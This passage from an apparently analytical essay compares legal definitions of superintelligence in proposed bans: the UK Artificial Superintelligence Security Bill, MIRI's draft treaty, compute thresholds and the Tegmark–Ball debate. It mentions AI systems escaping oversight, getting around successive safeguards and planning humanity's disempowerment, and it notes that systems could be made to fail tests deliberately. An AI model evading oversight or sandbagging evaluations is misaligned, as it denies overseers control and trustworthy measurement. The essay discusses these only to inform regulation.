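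| Precise | One can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | legal certainty, and the American rule against vague laws |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | the same |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and only the information people normally have | good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It still works after technical progress | good legislative practice |

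A law that breaks one of the first four may be invalid. In 1926, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The last two are only advice to legislators.

Schuett found that existing definitions of AI in general failed the first three requirements and clearly met only the last. He partly blames comparisons with human intelligence, because people disagree about what human intelligence is. He also expects any definition of AGI's generality to be too vague for a statute, and suggests that legislators instead define abilities that could lead to AGI.

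His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition makes no comparison with humans, but it is much too broad, because it includes chess programs that learn by playing against themselves, which nobody wants to ban.

### A comparison with every blank filled

A legislature that wanted to keep the human comparison could write something like this:

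> An AI system is a superintelligence if it passes at least 800 of the 1,000 tasks listed on 1 January 2027. It passes a task if graders prefer its work to a median practitioner's in at least 70% of blind comparisons. Practitioners may use any software sold before 2022. The system gets one attempt per task, may take no longer than the practitioner, and may use up to $100,000 of computing.

This 60-word definition settles most of the questions that current definitions leave open. "Humans" means people who do the task for a living, so neither an untrained adult nor a world champion sets the standard. A huge lead at one task counts as a single win, and a tie counts against the system because graders must prefer its work. The cut-off for software prevents practitioners from using modern chatbots. A system counts as a superintelligence if it wins 810 tasks but not if it wins 790.

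The clause is still incomplete. A "practitioner" at reading chest X-rays could mean any doctor or only a chest radiologist. A system might privately write a thousand answers and submit the best one, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as one attempt.

The number of graders also affects whether a system is banned. Suppose that on every task, 75% of all qualified graders would prefer the system's work. With ten graders per task, the system would reach the 70% margin on about 78% of the tasks and escape the ban. With 100, it would reach the margin on about 90% and be banned. The legislature could fix all these details in a schedule, but the definition would then be many pages long, and few non-experts could apply it.

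Testing one system on all 1,000 tasks could also cost up to $100 million in computing. If inspectors tested 30 practitioners per task to find the median, and each attempt took seven hours at $50 an hour, the human tests would cost another $10.5 million.

The clause would become outdated in several ways. Some listed tasks would go out of use, and new kinds of work would be missing from the list. By 2035, many practitioners would never have worked without AI, so they would probably do worse with 2021 software than their predecessors did, which would lower the human standard. The computing limit would also loosen. If the cost of running a given system falls fourfold each year, a system that costs $10 million per task in 2027 would come within the $100,000 limit about 3.3 years later.

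An exact threshold can still be in the wrong place. Like any required share, 80% could cover a harmless office assistant and miss a system that specializes in hacking. A developer could also make its system fail 201 tasks on purpose to stay below the threshold. This clause would give people like Katalina Hernandez, who want a ban with sharp thresholds, what they ask for, but it would measure general skill at work rather than what people fear.

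### The UK bill

A second approach is to define superintelligence by what frightens people. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, did this when it drafted a bill for the United Kingdom. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the draft.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that its second reading was due on 13 November. The government had already declined, telling reporters that the bill wasn't the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security.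 Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system whose capabilities to disable, replace, "circumvent" or undermine the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) would let it do "serious damage" to British security. Out-Law's report on the bill's introduction, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, quotes the same test, but with "capability" instead of "capabilities".

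This test doesn't require a system to be generally intelligent or better than people at ordinary work. A program that could disable the army's communications might qualify even if it couldn't write a letter, while a system that surpassed every living mathematician might not. This is a strange use of the word "superintelligence", and it may go against Schuett's advice that a definition should respect the ordinary meaning of words. However, the threshold is sensible for a law about national security.

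The wording leaves unclear whether a system must be able to get past all four authorities or only one. Any burglar who avoids arrest has "circumvented" the police, so the definition relies mostly on "serious damage" to exclude minor cases. The test also doesn't require the system to act alone, so a tool that made a hostile state's hackers much more effective could count as a superintelligence.

### Other definitions by dangerous ability

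The second test in the summary of Sanders and Casar's bill also refers to dangerous ability. So does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. ControlAI also has a second definition, in an amendment that Sobel supported and that ControlAI describes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

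| Text | What the system must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| UK bill | seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the authorities |
| Kill switch amendment | compromise national security, escape human oversight *and* upend international stability, all autonomously |
| Sanders and Casar, second test | plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
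| MIRI draft treaty | plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, through "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" |

These tests differ widely. A system that could cripple Britain's defences while remaining under its owner's control might meet the UK bill's test but would not meet the amendment's, even though the same organisation drafted both. A system that could seize power everywhere but not kill everyone would meet Sanders and Casar's test but not MIRI's.

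The word "undermining" could greatly lower the threshold in Sanders and Casar's definition. A network of propaganda accounts can undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity. A court could decide that undermining counts only when it is a means to disempowerment, or that the summary treats any serious undermining as an example of disempowerment.

MIRI's definition keeps a comparison with humans in the word "superhuman". Read strictly, it would exclude a system that could destroy humanity with human-level skill, for instance by running a million copies of an AI as skilled as an ordinary virologist. Scher and colleagues surely don't want that result, and they could delete "superhuman" and lose nothing, because requiring the ability to destroy humanity is already demanding enough. Elsewhere, they describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all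 cognitive tasks", which would exclude even more systems.

### Whether anyone could establish such an ability

It might seem easier to show that a system could overthrow a government than to show that it outperforms all humans, because an inspector would only need to find one method that would work. The inspector wouldn't need to identify the best human at each task, agree on a list of tasks or decide how to weight them.

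But nobody can run the test, because inspectors can't let a system try to overthrow a government the way they can let it play chess against a champion. They would have to test the steps separately, for example by having the system attack a copy of a military network or persuade volunteers to break a rule, and then estimate whether it could combine the steps in the real world.

Small disagreements about the steps become large disagreements about the result. Suppose a takeover needs five independent steps. An expert who gives the system a 90% chance at each step would estimate a 59% chance of overall success, while one who gives it 50% at each would estimate 3%. The steps also aren't independent, because a system that is good at one is likely to be good at others. It might also find a sixth step nobody had considered. Even if the experts agreed on 59%, the law would have to specify whether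 a system "can" do something it would probably, but not certainly, achieve.

The result also depends on the conditions the system runs under. A model on a sealed computer can't disable an army, but ten thousand copies of it with internet access might. None of the four texts specifies which conditions to assume, so a court would have to decide.

This definition also still involves a comparison with humans, because whether a system can neutralise the police depends on how good the police are. The baseline is now the British state instead of a person. As with any rising baseline, a system could stop qualifying without changing, for instance if the government improved its computer security, though it would also be less dangerous.

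Schuett rated definitions by ability highly for precision and practicability, but his examples were simple ones, such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its environment, which is quick to test. A definition based on the ability to overthrow a government is easy to understand and probably flexible enough to last for decades, but it is neither precise nor practicable.

### Precursor skills and "meaningful increase"

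ControlAI's draft deals with this difficulty by also regulating four "precursor skills", which inspectors could test more easily:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money or credit to pay for services, staff or other resources
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". It still counts as acting independently if a person merely approves its plan or carries out its instructions. The home secretary could add more skills to the list.

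Inspectors could measure some of these skills quite well. The draft lets them test a company's systems without the company watching and bars the company from keeping the detailed results, which would help keep test questions secret. But the list is broad. For example, an adaptive trading program that earns enough to rent a server arguably has the third skill.

The draft makes it a crime to work intentionally towards a "material improvement" in one of these skills, rather than to have the skill, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In the section on safety precautions, an improvement is material if a qualified expert would see it as a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. The draft doesn't define "material" for the crime, but a court would probably use the same explanation.

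"Meaningful increase" compares an AI system with an earlier AI system rather than with a human. This avoids having to choose a human baseline, but it still requires an AI baseline. Suppose a student trains a small model whose success rate on a set of hacking exercises rises from 1% to 5%, while a leading company's model goes from 90% to 93%. The student's model has improved fivefold but is still nearly harmless, and the company's model is far more dangerous even though it has barely improved by that measure.

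The draft also doesn't specify the starting point for measuring improvement. Ten updates that each added two percentage points could raise a model from 40% to 60% without any single update counting as a meaningful increase. The home secretary could set numerical thresholds, but under the draft these would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof.

Another power in the draft avoids this problem because it depends on how skilled a system is, not on how much it has improved. The home secretary could order a company to stop if a system's skill was approaching a level that posed "a material risk to the security of the United Kingdom". This test fits the danger better, but somebody would still have to decide what the level was.

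The draft could also cover developers making ordinary progress. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking. If a company's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, even unintentionally, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop a superintelligence. The company would then be reckless if a reasonable developer with the same knowledge wouldn't have gone ahead. ControlAI could reply that this is the purpose of the bill, since a ban that applied only to the finished system would come too late.

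The draft separately prohibits work on automating AI research "to a substantial extent", which leaves unclear how much is substantial. This ban covers only systems that choose their own aims or methods without a person's approval before each important stage. For the four skills, the draft disregards people whose involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for automated research. A company might therefore comply by having someone approve each important stage without reviewing it, unless a court required real scrutiny.

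### Ball and Tegmark on doing without a definition

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that a law needs no definition of superintelligence. He made this case in November 2025, a month after the institute published its petition, on the podcast Doom Debates. He was debating Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has a transcript.

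Ball argued that a ban would require a statutory definition, and that any plausible one would prohibit systems that people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of science into a decade or less, and was better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening humanity. He said that in practice a ban would allow the next GPT model and prohibit the one after it.

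The system Ball imagined would probably count as a superintelligence under the 60-word clause, depending on the task list. It might not meet the UK bill's main test or MIRI's, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and law without being able to defeat an army. His objection is therefore strong against definitions based on general performance but weaker against those based on dangerous ability. However, he also expected the system to speed up AI research, so the UK draft's rules on precursors might still prohibit building it.

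Tegmark replied that the law was easy to write and didn't need to mention superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, as drug companies do with medicines. The standards might require that the system wouldn't teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that its developer could keep it under control. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused children to be born without arms or legs. Banning drugs with that effect would have been foolish, he said, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead ask companies to measure all the side effects and then weigh them against the benefits.

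Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent statements for a system as general as a leading AI model. He also feared that a regulator with such broad powers would be drawn into other issues, such as job losses, and that established businesses would use it to block competition.

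Tegmark answered that regulators can ask for a limit on the risk instead of a proof of safety. He said that the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Ball accepted the principle but thought applying it was much more complicated.

Tegmark is right that a bound on risk can replace a proof, but the reactor example also supports Ball. To show by experience alone that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 a year, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. If two independent safety systems each fail in one emergency out of 100, both will fail in one out of 10,000. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model, and its safeguards may not fail independently, because a capable model that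 got around one might try to get around the next.

Tegmark would have the regulator reject companies' systems until they supplied evidence of safety. If they couldn't, his proposal would work as a ban on the most advanced AI, which is roughly what his institute's petition asks for. The proposal would shift the disagreement from what superintelligence is to how much evidence is enough.

A law that sets safety standards without defining *superintelligence* would also still need to say who must apply. Tegmark suggested covering systems that plausible experts think could cause harm, but that definition is vague. Drug regulators have the same problem. American law defines a drug largely by its intended use, such as treating a disease, but a general AI model has no single intended use.

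Ball favored some regulation. He agreed that lawsuits are a poor remedy for catastrophes, since the damages could exceed everything a company owns. He had also supported SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risks, after OpenAI's o1 model convinced him that AI might soon help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. He preferred standards that grew out of experience over a decade or more, even if superintelligence arrived before then. Tegmark thought this approach had worked for cars, where people learned from accidents, but that even one mistake with superintelligence would be too many.

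### Limits on computing power

One way to decide who must apply is by the amount of computing used to train a model, which officials can measure before the model exists. An international limit has been proposed before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

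MIRI's draft treaty relies on such limits much more than on its definition of superintelligence. It counts the arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| New model, up to 10^22 operations | no approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 | prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | prohibited |

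Under the treaty, anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, so an inspector would never have to show what the finished system could do. The limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill starts at 10^25, ten times MIRI's limit. ControlAI's draft sets no limit, but would make the largest suppliers of computing power keep a register of their customers.

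The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster of that size, running at half its maximum speed, would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and about four years to reach the 10^24 operations needed to train a prohibited model.

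Limits on computing are precise and practicable, but they measure an ingredient, as the nuclear thresholds do. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Because better training methods would gradually make any fixed limit too high, the treaty also restricts research into them and lets its chief official change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. An entirely new kind of AI that needed few specialised chips would be harder to control, and Scher and colleagues expect the treaty would have to change if one appeared.

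The limits also don't count the computing used to run a finished model, so they would have treated o3's low-compute and high-compute runs alike. Yet a limit on training could prohibit a large weather-forecasting model that threatened nobody.

### Combining the tests

None of these approaches meets all of Schuett's requirements. The grades below are rough. Safety standards are not graded because the result would depend on the particular standards.

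| Approach | Not too wide | Not too narrow | Precise | Understandable | Practicable | Flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60-word comparison | no | no | mostly | partly | at great cost | no |
| Ability to overcome a state or humanity | mostly | mostly | no | yes | no | yes |
| Precursor skills | no | mostly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Computing limit | no | no | yes | partly | yes | only with regular updates |

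Schuett recommends combining several elements in one definition, and the approaches here do have different weaknesses. The effect depends on whether the drafter joins them with "and" or with "or". Suppose there are 100 systems, ten of them dangerous. A computing limit covers 30 systems, including nine of the dangerous ones, and a test of precursor skills covers 25, including eight. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the combinations would cover roughly the following:

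| Rule | Dangerous systems covered | Harmless systems covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing limit alone | 9 of 10 | 21 of 90 |
| Skills test alone | 8 of 10 | 17 of 90 |
| Both ("and") | 7 of 10 | 4 of 90 |
| Either ("or") | 10 of 10 | 34 of 90 |

Schuett's own example uses "and", because his main complaint about AI definitions is that they are too broad. Sanders and Casar use "or" between their two tests, a natural choice for someone who thinks missing one dangerous system is much worse than banning 34 harmless ones.
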